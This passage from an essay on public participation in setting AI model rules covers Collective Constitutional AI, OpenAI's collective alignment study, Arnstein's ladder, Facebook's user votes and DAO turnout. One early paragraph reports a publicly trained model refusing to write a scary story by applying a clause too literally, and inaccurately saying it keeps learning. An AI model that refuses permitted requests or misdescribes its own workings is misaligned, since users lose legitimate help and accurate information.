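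The most direct evidence comes from questions that two of the researchers wrote to bring out differences between the models. The Public model answered that the moon landing was not a fake and explained the evidence, while the Standard model replied that it had no view on controversial claims. When asked whether to ban dogfights to the death, the Public model answered yes because they are cruel, and the Standard model declined to advise. These answers fit the public's preference for facts. But the researchers had read both constitutions before writing the questions and picked out notable examples, so the answers show that the models can differ but don't show how often.

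Some examples suggest that the Public model followed the wording of the public's clauses but not their likely meaning. When asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model refused, while the Standard model began one. The researchers traced the refusal to a clause that favours the response that is "least scary". Whoever proposed that AI should not be scary may have been thinking of threatening machines, and it seems unlikely that many voters wanted to ban scary stories. When asked whether it could learn, the Public model said that it was continuously improving and got smarter with more data. This matched a clause about learning from mistakes, but the Standard model answered more accurately that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with new experiences. The public had also voted for several clauses about honesty and accuracy.

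*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares language models to judges, who must apply general rules to cases nobody foresaw. In those terms, the 1,002 participants helped write the law but could not appeal when the model misapplied it.

The translators could do better with little extra work. They might collect 50 requests that their rule should cover and 50 that it shouldn't, including the charity's appeal and the newspaper's party manifesto, and run them through the model before and after training. The members could then judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If they preferred the old model's answers when the request was for the manifesto, they would know that the rule or the training needed more work.

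### Later tests of written principles

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, tested how well a model follows each principle it is trained on. They trained a small open model on Anthropic's 58 principles, gave the trained model and the original the same 300 requests, and had another AI model judge which answer better fitted each principle. If training had made no difference, the trained model would have won about half the comparisons. It won 63 per cent on avoiding aggression and 62 per cent on caution about medical advice, but only 26 per cent on friendliness and 25 per cent on putting humanity first. Across all 58 principles, it won 45.5 per cent, slightly worse than chance.

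Even so, the trained model did better than the original on all three of the researchers' safety tests. A model can evidently become safer without following most of its principles more closely, so it is risky to treat good safety scores as proof that a constitution worked.

Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that models learn specific prohibitions more easily than broad, positive ideals. If so, a model would learn the public's constitution less easily, since most of its clauses are positive, than the translators' rule, which forbids one fairly specific thing. But the evidence is limited, because the researchers used a small model, a simpler method that skipped the revision stage, and a judge of the same size and family as the model it judged. The principle with the worst result, on ethical sensitivity, was negative, so vagueness may matter more than whether a rule is positive.

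In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the staff's sorting and merging with software. They started with people's written reasons for preferring one AI answer to another and survey responses about the values AI should have. A language model rewrote these as principles, and the software grouped similar ones, summarised each group and chose the highest-scoring. For comparison, the researchers built a second constitution with an older method that infers principles from people's choices alone.

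Of 51 people who compared the two constitutions, 41 preferred the one based on reasons and values. But when 50 others rated principles from both constitutions one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either set. Ratings of individual principles are therefore a poor guide to which constitution people would choose. This is a difficulty for Collective Constitutional AI, because its participants voted only on single statements. Bell and colleagues say that stakeholders should discuss and ratify any constitution their method produces before developers train a model on it.

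They also trained a model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on MMLU and showed almost the same bias on BBQ, the test on which the public's constitution had made the clearest difference. But when the models answered 100 hostile requests, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of the answers from the model trained on reasons and values, and 37 per cent of those from the other model. Standard benchmarks may therefore have missed some of the changes, good or bad, that the public's constitution made in 2023.

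Commercial developers also have trouble getting models to follow written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) compared companies' models with their own published guidelines and found a compliance gap of nearly 20 per cent between providers. Detailed rules do not remove the need for judgement. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) cites research in which both people and models still had a lot of discretion when judging answers against a detailed specification. The public's 75 one-line clauses leave far more room for interpretation.

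Developers have also used constitutions for national and open models. The Swiss AI Initiative aligned its model Apertus with principles drawn from Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which also warns that this kind of training can make small models break down. Thomson is a model that others can adapt to their own country's values. Its developers trained it on an open constitution that anyone may modify. *Thomson* (2026) welcomes community input but describes alignment with the constitution as "an aspiration rather than a solved problem".

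A cheaper approach requires no training. *Reflect* (2026) describes a method in which a model reads the whole constitution along with the user's request, drafts an answer, rates the draft against the principles, and then criticises and revises it. This would suit the translators, because their host could add a rule the day after a meeting and withdraw it just as quickly. Each answer would take more computing, and, as with other standing instructions, anyone given a copy of the weights would not receive the rule with them.

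Anthropic had the skills and computers to train a model on the public's principles, but in October 2023 Claude still used a constitution that Anthropic's employees had curated. Allen and colleagues found in 2026 that AI companies had explored democratic ways of choosing a model's values but had not meaningfully adopted them, and they saw little incentive for companies to give up control.

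## Consultation and binding authority

The 1,002 Americans whose statements shaped the Public model could not make Anthropic release it or use their constitution for Claude. Anthropic and CIP had consulted them. Consultation means asking for people's views before making a decision oneself, whereas binding authority lets the group decide. The two are easy to confuse because a good consultation, like a good election, can have a representative sample, a careful vote and published data.

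### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US government on citizen participation, saw the same confusion in federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. The table applies them to the translators and the company that hosts their model.

| Rung | What people can do | What the host might offer the translators |
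|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to somebody else's plan | Lists members as "advisers" on its website |
| 2. Therapy | Receive help for their supposed failings | Runs a course to cure members' fear of AI |
| 3. Informing | Learn what officials have decided | Emails members its policy on political work |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions that officials may ignore | Surveys members about the policy |
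| 5. Placation | Advise, often from a few seats on a board | Gives members two of nine seats on its policy committee |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate with officials | Agrees to change the policy only jointly |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the seats | Gives members five of the nine seats |
| 8. Citizen control | Run the whole programme | Hands over the servers and the staff |

Arnstein called manipulation and therapy "non-participation" and classed informing, consultation and placation as tokenism. Only from partnership upwards did citizens have power.

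One of her examples of bad consultation is a public meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, where residents demanded to know why they had no part in drafting a funding proposal. The officials responded by holding a vote on each component, asking who favoured a health clinic and who opposed it. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. The American participants' votes for a respectful AI had the same weakness.

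Consultation can still change a decision. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed lessons in shopping because local storekeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that those storekeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The residents persuaded the planners, but they would have had no remedy if the planners had gone ahead with the lessons.

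Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder is a simplification, since real programmes might need 150 rungs and citizens and officials each disagree among themselves about what they want. The ladder also measures only power, so the twelve translators who hold the passwords would be on the top rung regardless of what the other 288 think of them.

### A test for binding authority

On the upper rungs, unlike the lower ones, the group's decision can stand against the operator's wishes. If the translators vote to ban political advertising and their host dislikes such work anyway, the ban will take effect whether or not the vote was binding. The vote is tested only when the host wants the work, for example because a political party offers a large fee. Even frequent agreement between a group and an operator is therefore no evidence that the group has authority.

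An operator that gives in to a group may still hold the authority, because it may have changed its mind, as the Denver planners did. The group's decision is binding only if the group can enforce it, for example through a contract. Its authority can also be conditional, as when Facebook promised to obey its users' votes if enough of them took part.

Operators can avoid the test by asking only about matters on which they are willing to give way. A group may then win every vote and look more powerful than it is, so it matters who writes the questions.

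The Holly+ token holders fail the test because Herndon can veto any use of her voice. The choirs fail it too, since Serpentine may license their recordings commercially without asking them. In both cases, though, the person or institution that makes the final decision is much closer to the members than a large AI company is to its users.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to gather public feedback and incorporate it into its systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Collective Alignment team aims to make AI more democratic*. In early pilots, about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes some changes in that February's version to the pilots but does not identify those changes, so outsiders cannot trace the participants' influence.

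OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) is much more detailed. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their native language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and was not asked to read the Model Spec. The researchers had chosen prompts for which the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. Every prompt came with four answers, three that the researchers had generated to cover a range of realistic views and one from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants ranked the answers, gave their reasons, scored a list of criteria and added their own.

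The researchers then built a Model Spec Ranker, a language model instructed to put the same four answers in the order that best fits the Spec. When the ranker used GPT-5 Thinking, participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

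The 80 per cent agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Four answers make six pairs, and OpenAI's discussion of "pairwise preferences" suggests that it compared the rankings pair by pair. If the ranker's order is A, B, C, D and a participant's is A, C, B, D, they agree on five of the six pairs, or 83 per cent. But two random rankings would agree on half the pairs on average, so the baseline is 50 per cent rather than zero.

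It is also unclear how much of the agreement is with the Spec itself. OpenAI concedes that the ranker had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the text. A model that predicts people's preferences well might agree with participants fairly often without being given any rules. A useful check would be to have the same model rank the answers without the Spec and measure how far the agreement falls.

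### From rankings to rules

OpenAI tried two ways to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated version, a reasoning model examined cases where participants and the ranker differed, drafted new wording, and used the ranker to test whether the wording brought them closer. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model then judged whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but one person could not read all the responses if a million people took part.

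Both methods infer a general rule from particular answers. Someone who prefers one campaign speech to another has not necessarily endorsed a policy on campaign speeches. OpenAI says the only way to be sure would be to ask people directly about the proposed change and its effects, but it did not show participants the final proposals.

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, weighing participants' preferences against product changes already under way, safety policy and risks not visible in the data. It also warned that a proposal was less likely to succeed if it concerned a rule high in the Model Spec's order of authority. The company's usual procedure gives outsiders no vote. As OpenAI described it in 2026, anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group from several departments approves the final text.

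The study was therefore consultation in Arnstein's sense, though it was far more careful than the New Haven meeting. OpenAI published the data and listed the study's weaknesses, including the small sample and the researchers' choice of prompts.

### Political content and erotica

OpenAI divided the proposals into clarifications of what the Spec already intended and changes of principle. One clarification it adopted concerned political content. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study, the new wording allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" with the same exception, and adds that this applies to content about any politician, party or campaign.

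Many participants also wanted models to write political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because someone might use its models to target voters individually on a large scale. A large share wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already intended to allow this but postponed it, saying safeguards needed more research and product work. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same two outcomes.

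The adopted wording would matter to the translators if they rented an OpenAI model. A client's leaflet for all voters would be acceptable, and presumably so would the same leaflet in nine languages. If the client wanted the Polish version to play on the particular fears of Polish immigrants, the exception would apply. The cooperative's vote on either leaflet would not have changed the Spec.

OpenAI's later decisions about erotica show how little the participants' preference settled. In October 2025, less than two months after the study, the company announced that it would allow erotica for adult users. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the chief executive defended the decision against critics. By March 2026 the company was retreating. *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (Axios, 2026) attributes the retreat to a push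 for revenue from business customers and to problems in testing, including trouble removing references to incest and bestiality. The company therefore postponed, announced and then backed away from the feature within about seven months. There is no sign that it consulted the participants again, although its reasons for these changes may have been good.

### The Model Spec of October 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI said that public feedback had led to many changes in its Model Spec since 2024, and that it was investing in feedback mechanisms, including collective alignment. Seven months later, it published a substantially reorganised version. The guidance is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions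 and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

It is unclear whether the public helped choose the five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a detailed summary, mentions no survey behind the update, though there may have been one. It reports that OpenAI will keep improving the Spec as it learns from research, use and feedback. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. People can therefore comment on a text that is already in force.

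The public might have had views on some of the changes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. But OpenAI had removed separate sections on loving humanity and being curious, which Mowshowitz thinks was a mistake. It had also moved the principle on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. That move may make little practical difference, but it shows that OpenAI decides both the content of a rule and who may override it.

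### The public constitution after 2023

According to its model card for the Claude 3 models, released in March 2024, Anthropic added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, drawn from its research on Collective Constitutional AI. The principle fits that experiment's results on disability. This is the clearest case so far of a public consultation changing the rules of a widely used model.

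Still, the public's constitution had 75 clauses, and Anthropic chose which idea to keep without asking the participants whether they would have picked the same one. There is no record of Anthropic adopting any other clause, although some of the public's ideas were already in its own list.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole list. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) explains that Claude had trouble applying the earlier instructions to new situations. The new constitution describes at length what Anthropic wants and why. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls it a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

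*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) was written mainly by Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, according to Vice. The document lists Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, names Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky and "several Claude models" among many other contributors, and thanks external reviewers. Experts from outside the company could therefore comment on it, but there is no record of a public vote or of a survey like the one in 2023.

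The new essay format makes public contributions harder to trace. In 2023, someone could compare a participant's statement with a one-line clause and see whether it had been included. Now a principle about disability might influence several paragraphs of a long essay, or none. The essay may well produce better behaviour than a list, but Anthropic would have to keep a separate record to show what the public had contributed.

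Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they want, compared with the 1,002 people who took part in 2023. Its foreword uses their answers to illustrate the benefits of AI, such as a worker in Colombia who had time to cook with their mother. The 81,000 users answered a broader question than the 2023 participants did and came less close to writing a rule.

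### Global Dialogues and the Stanford forums

CIP went on to run Global Dialogues, a series of international consultations about AI. In 2025 it held six rounds with more than 10,000 people in all, on subjects such as trust in AI and relationships with chatbots. The repeated rounds make it possible to see whether opinions change as people gain experience of the technology, which a single survey cannot do. But CIP does not operate the models that most participants use, so it can only publish the results and try to persuade the companies that do. No record has come to light of a company changing a particular rule or product because of them. (Independent evaluators can also turn such results into tests of how models behave.)

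Meta has held forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab in which participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again. A forum in October 2023 had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Most thought that chatbots should be able to use people's past conversations to improve their answers, as long as people knew about it. In 2025, the lab began working with several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal, on a joint forum about AI agents.

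Meta later gave its AI assistant a memory for details from earlier conversations. This matches what the participants wanted, but Meta had an obvious commercial reason to build it anyway, since rival chatbots already had the feature. No public document seems to show that Meta had planned something different before the forum, or that it designed the notice to users in response to the discussions. Without such evidence, the match does not establish whether the participants or Meta decided, and the same is true of OpenAI's 80 per cent.

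### The case for a company veto

The companies have good reasons to keep the final decision. Participants in OpenAI's study compared four answers to one prompt at a time, and some harms appear only when a model gives millions of answers. A letter adapted to one voter's worries may look helpful, but a campaign that sends a different letter to every voter in a country could be manipulative, and nobody could see that by ranking four letters. OpenAI makes a similar point about erotica, which participants considered without weighing children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent on a model.

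A vote cannot give an operator permission to break the law, and lawsuits will usually target the operator rather than the survey participants. Some dangers also need a faster response than a vote allows. If users discover that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, the operator should be able to block those answers without waiting for a vote.

Critics can accept all this and still object to an unlimited veto. Participants did not see the trade-offs because the study did not present any, and OpenAI says that people need more context and time to deliberate. Arnstein described the same problem in 1969. Surveys kept finding that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women did not know what else they could ask for. If they had known that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. The remedy was to tell them about their options,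 and the Stanford forums show that companies can inform well over a thousand people at a time.

A veto justified by safety can also serve other purposes. One of the Spec's stated goals is to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate", which covers legal and public pressure as well as danger to users, and the retreat from erotica had both commercial and technical causes. However, both refusals in OpenAI's study kept the rules stricter than participants wanted, so they are poor evidence that the company overrules the public to sell more. People worried about mass political targeting may also be glad that the vote was not binding.

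This suggests treating votes to tighten a rule differently from votes to loosen one. An operator that must obey a new ban usually loses some business, whereas one that must permit a new use may have to help with something dangerous. The distinction is imperfect, because a ban on medical answers, for example, could hurt people who have no doctor. But treating the votes differently would let a collective bind the operator on many questions without letting it order the operator to take a serious risk.

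Other proposals would change who holds the power or how openly they use it. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI laboratories and national governments. Independence would stop a company from choosing the questions, but the assembly would still need a law or an agreement to make companies follow its decisions. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* makes the much smaller request that Anthropic promise to always consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and to say so publicly if it overrides either of them. This would give the public no vote, but the duty to disclose could easily be extended to public consultations, so that people would at least know when a company had overruled them.

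The translators can get more than that, because they are negotiating with a host, not the model's owner. Their contract could require the host to apply any rule the members pass within 30 days. The host could refuse only if it named a law the rule would break or a specific danger it would create, and an arbitrator chosen by both sides would settle disputes. If the members then voted to ban political advertising, the host would have to turn down the political party's fee.

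The host might not sign such a contract. The translators' best argument is that they hold the weights and can take them to another company. ChatGPT's users can also leave, but OpenAI keeps the model.

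## Low participation

Suppose the host signs that contract and the translators vote on whether to ban political advertising. Only 63 of the 300 members take part, and the ban passes by 36 votes to 27. The host has to turn down the political party's fee, and asks why 36 people should be able to make it lose a client.

Low turnout is often accompanied by two other problems. The people who voted may not represent the views of the members who stayed away, and they may know little about the question. For example, some may not have realised that the ban would cover a charity's appeal before a referendum.

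Low turnout alone need not change the result. Suppose 180 members would allow the leaflets and 120 would ban them. If 21 per cent of each camp had voted, the total would still have been 63 votes, with 38 for allowing the leaflets and 25 for banning them. The ban passed because 30 per cent of its supporters voted but only 15 per cent of its opponents did.

A group can also avoid one problem and still have another. OpenAI recruited its participants, about a thousand people, so it did not depend on turnout, but they all had to read English. Only 37 singers took part in the choral vote, though they could first join video calls about how developers would train the models.

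### Why abstaining can be reasonable

A member who wants to influence the result has to weigh the effort of voting against her chance of changing anything. Her vote breaks the deadlock only if the other votes are tied. Suppose N other people vote, N is even, and each of them is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest. Of the 2ᴺ equally likely combinations of votes, N! / ((N/2)!)² are ties. When N is large, this makes the chance of a tie approximately:

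√(2 / (πN))

A voter's chance of deciding the outcome is roughly 5 per cent with 300 other voters and 0.08 per cent with a million. If getting her way is worth 100 euros to her, her vote is worth about 5 euros with 300 other voters and 8 cents with a million. An hour of her time spent reading about the question is worth more than either amount.

Even these figures are usually too high, because the formula assumes an evenly balanced electorate. If each of the 300 has a 55 per cent chance of supporting the ban, the chance of a tie falls to about 1 per cent, and at 60 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. With a million voters, even a 51 per cent chance of support reduces it to about 1 in 10⁹⁰. Real voters are also not independent, since they persuade one another and read the same news. But each vote matters more when others stay at home. With only 30 other voters, each equally likely to vote either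 way, the chance of a tie is about one in seven, so it would not make sense for everybody to abstain.

Many people vote anyway, some because they think it is their duty, want to put their opinion on record, or were asked to by a friend. Others care about how the decision affects everyone else, which can make even a small chance of breaking a tie matter to them. In an evenly split vote, the chance of a tie falls only with the square root of the number of voters, while the number of people affected may grow in proportion to the number of voters. If the right decision is worth 100 euros to each of a million people, a 0.08 per cent chance of bringing it about is worth about 80,000 euros to them together.

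A member may vote out of a sense of duty without reading the proposal. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes that few token holders become well informed, and that some are investors who spread their money over many projects partly to avoid studying each one. A translator who knows nothing about political advertising may even help her colleagues by abstaining from a vote on it, if those who do vote know more and want roughly what she wants.

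### Facebook's three votes

Facebook ran the largest experiment in letting users vote on a platform's rules. The experiment did not concern a generative model, but Facebook's users had about as much power over the company as ChatGPT's users have over OpenAI.

In early 2009 Facebook changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information after they had left. After users protested, the company withdrew the change and promised them a vote on its main policies, though not on its products (Facebook, 2009). Under the rules it proposed, a policy change would go to a vote if more than 7,000 users commented on it. The result would bind the company only if more than 30 per cent of active users voted, counting as active anyone who had visited in the past 30 days.

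A Facebook spokesman told Wong (*Digital Life*, 2009) that the company did not want a "vocal minority" to decide. Wong calculated that a binding vote would need 52.5 million voters, and suspected that Facebook would never have to make a change its users had suggested.

| Vote | Votes cast | Share of active users | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 0.32% | 74% for the new terms | Adopted them |
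| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for keeping the old policies | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.06% | 88% for keeping the old policies | Adopted the new ones and abolished voting |

Facebook's first vote asked users to choose between two sets of terms. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reports that the two were so similar that finding the differences took an hour. Turnout was about a hundredth of the 30 per cent that the rules required, but Facebook still adopted its own text, which most voters had backed. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reports that the company considered lowering the threshold. It evidently did not, since the same threshold applied three years later.

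By then Facebook had more than 900 million users. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems set up a website that helped people post the 7,000 comments needed for a second vote. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* reproduces the company's statement that 297,883 voters wanted to keep the existing policies. Facebook replaced those policies because the vote was only advisory.

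In November 2012 Facebook proposed to end voting altogether. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Schrage (2012) explained for the company that the 7,000-comment trigger for a vote had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. Earlier that year, in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012), he had argued that regulators in the United States and Ireland now held Facebook to account. Users voted on the proposal as part of a package of policy changes. EPIC, a privacy group that had urged Facebook to withdraw the package, reported in *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012) that users voted against it by 589,141 to 79,731. A binding result would have needed about 318 million voters. Facebook adopted the package, and Schrage said in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) that the comments, unlike the votes, had led to some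 revisions.

Facebook therefore waived the threshold when voters agreed with the company and applied it both times they disagreed. Users lost both of those votes, which were held in 2012 and were the only ones that tested their authority.

All three problems were present. *A Democracy called Facebook?*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, analysed 5,269 comments from the weeks around the final vote. Many users complained that they had heard about the vote too late, and some had found the notice in a spam folder. Schrage says the company also announced it in people's news feeds. But in a 2010 experiment on 61 million users, Facebook messages raised turnout at a congressional election, and the paper finds no comparable effort for Facebook's own votes. Many other comments were copied declarations about data ownership, based on the false belief that Facebook owned everything its users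 posted. The company's complaint about the quality of comments therefore had some basis, although it could have changed what triggered a vote and kept the voting system.

No one can tell whether the 668,872 voters were representative, because they selected themselves and were probably angrier than other users. A random sample of 1,000 users would have measured the opinion of all billion to within about three percentage points.

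In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Democracy Theatre on Facebook*, security researchers at Cambridge accuse the company of wanting only the appearance of democracy. Goldman (2012), in *Facebook Isn’t–and Shouldn’t Be–A Democracy*, agrees that the threshold was far too high but argues that users never wanted to govern Facebook. The turnout is weak evidence for that, because even people who care a great deal have little reason to vote when a result needs 318 million votes to count.

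### Turnout in DAOs

Members of a DAO have more reason to vote than Facebook's users did, since they chose to join and often own tokens whose price may depend on the decisions, but most still do not vote. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an average participation rate of 6.3 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in traditional corporations. The corporate figure is not quite comparable if it counts shares, since many belong to large funds that vote routinely. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) counts any member who has ever voted on the blockchain or submitted a proposal, and still reports a median of only 4.16 per cent. Participation tended to be higher in smaller DAOs, where each vote is more likely to affect the result.

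*The rise and fall of DAOstack* (Davó et al., 2025) follows all 92 DAOs on DAOstack, a software platform for setting up and running DAOs, from the platform's launch to its end. Half of the DAOs had three members or fewer. In the 23 with real activity, about 65 per cent of members never voted, and 8 per cent voted on the average proposal. Two experimental DAOs enrolled nearly 7,800 people automatically, and almost none of them voted, so the 65 per cent must either be an average across DAOs or leave those two out.

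In the two most active groups, very different turnout percentages represented similar numbers of voters. dOrg, a cooperative of 34 members, averaged 11 per cent per proposal, or about four voters, while dxDAO, with 575 members, averaged 0.8 per cent, or about five. dxDAO's members had 2,356 proposals to consider in under four years, more than one a day, and nobody with another job could have studied them all.

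Low turnout does not seem to have destroyed DAOstack, because dxDAO outlasted almost every other group on the platform. Davó and colleagues blame several weaknesses that built up over time. Members had to pay a blockchain fee for each vote, and two of the six members interviewed had stopped voting because it cost too much. When fees on Ethereum rose in 2020, activity there declined. DAOstack had already opened a version on a cheaper blockchain, where more than 30 DAOs started, but their members soon abandoned most of them. Users also helped govern DAOstack through a DAO, which broke up after its members and the company disagreed about its aims.

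No new groups joined after 2020, and some existing groups left for rivals such as Snapshot, where voting is free. The developers stopped supporting the software in 2021, and its only web interface went offline in 2022. dxDAO ran its own copy until its members voted to leave in April 2023. The interviews took place after the decline had begun and covered only committed users, so they may be weak evidence of why ordinary members lost interest.

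### Quorums, delegation and payment

A quorum, the minimum turnout for a valid vote, stops a handful of people from deciding for everyone, but it can also let opponents defeat a proposal by not voting. Suppose the translators require 100 voters, and 90 members support a ban while 15 oppose it. The ban passes if all 105 vote, but fails if the 15 opponents don't, because turnout is then only 90. The cooperative can avoid this by instead requiring a minimum number of votes in favour, such as 75, because opponents then gain nothing by not voting.

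A quorum also does little to guarantee broad participation when it counts tokens instead of people. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, examined 54 DAOs. In about two thirds of those whose quorum they could assess, the largest delegate, who votes with other people's tokens, could meet it alone. They stress that this is an arithmetic result and does not show that anyone has taken control, though low turnout does increase the influence of large holders.

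DAOstack normally required half of all voting power to support a proposal, but it let people bet on which proposals would pass. If enough money backed a proposal, it needed only a majority of the votes cast. The bets predicted results well, since 97 per cent of the proposals they fast-tracked passed. The designers had expected independent outsiders to bet, but 83 per cent of bets came from members betting on their own DAO's proposals. Nearly a third of proposals had bets from the people who wrote them. The system let groups make decisions with few voters, but it also let wealthier members speed up the proposals they wanted.

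Delegation deals with the shortage of attention more directly. A translator who has no time to study political advertising could give her vote on that subject to a colleague who has the time, and take it back if she dislikes the result. *Democratic Voting in DAOs* (Ford, 2026) recommends delegation as a way to find accountable expertise on complex questions. But a few people may end up with most of the votes. In the DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues studied, the ten largest delegates typically held 98 per cent of the delegated votes.

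*Democracy for DAOs* (Okutan, Schmid and Pignolet, 2025) reports much higher participation in 14 DAOs where voting is free. Members lock up tokens to obtain votes, earn rewards for voting, and can delegate by setting their votes to follow those of other members on each topic. Participation averaged 64 per cent and ranged from about 54 to 80 per cent. One of the researchers works for DFINITY, which develops the blockchain these DAOs run on.

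The 64 per cent measures voting power, not people, and includes votes cast automatically by following someone else. Participation was usually lower on critical proposals, such as payments from the treasury, probably because setting up following for them takes extra effort. This suggests that many members were not looking at individual proposals. The average approval rate of 96.8 per cent could mean that members agreed, or that they were all following the same people. Since all 14 DAOs used payment, delegation and free voting together, the study cannot show how much each contributed.

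Paying people to vote does not give them a reason to read about the question, and it can attract people who will vote as instructed. Ford describes how organisers hired real people to act as puppets on Idena, a network that paid its participants and tried to give each real person one vote. The translators would do better to pay members to attend a meeting where they hear from both sides, but they could not afford to do that for all 300 on every question.

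### Choosing by lottery

Under sortition, a group chooses its decision makers by lottery, often with quotas so that the panel resembles the membership. The translators could afford to pay a panel of 25, balanced by language and by how much political work members do, to spend two days on the question. This tackles all three problems, because the panel has full turnout by design, the quotas make it more representative, and its members have time to learn. They also have more reason to learn, because each has about a 16 per cent chance of breaking a tie if each of the other 24 is equally likely to vote either way.

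Landemore and Audrey Tang argue that a citizens' assembly might help AI laboratories and governments slow down together. They think all sides would gain from slowing down, but each fears the others will race ahead. Mutual trust would require verification and a witness that every side finds credible, and Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators hired by the laboratories could reassure a rival government. An assembly chosen by lot might do better, since no laboratory would have picked its members.

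Lotteries also have a participation problem, because people can decline an invitation. Quotas correct for this only on the characteristics that organisers think to measure, so a panel with the right mix of languages might still overrepresent people who enjoy meetings.

### Reweighting the people who rate a model's answers

Developers often train models on raters' choices between pairs of answers, but these raters seldom resemble the public. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) tries to correct this by giving each rater a weight equal to their chance of being selected for a representative panel.

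Suppose a pool contains 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, but the population is split evenly between the two groups. A balanced panel of 20 needs ten of each. Each graduate has a 10 in 80 chance of a place and each non-graduate a 10 in 20 chance, so a non-graduate's choices count four times as much as a graduate's in training. The two groups then have equal influence overall. When there are several characteristics to balance, the researchers use an algorithm that makes the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

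If πᵢ is rater i's chance of selection, k is the size of the panel and Lᵢ is the model's average error on that rater's choices, training tries to minimise:

(1/k) × (π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ)

This equals the average error over all the panels the lottery might draw, so developers can imitate a representative panel without discarding anyone's data. The researchers also tried the simpler method of drawing one panel and training only on its members' choices.

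The researchers used a public dataset with 1,394 raters and set quotas for seven characteristics of American adults, including age, education and religion. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members. They then trained small Llama models and tested how well the models' answers fit the 75 clauses of the public constitution from Collective Constitutional AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the answers.

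For the largest model, the version trained on the weighted pool beat the version trained on the unweighted pool in only 52 per cent of comparisons, where 50 would mean no difference. The version trained on the single panel beat the unweighted version in 62 per cent. Both advantages grew with model size.

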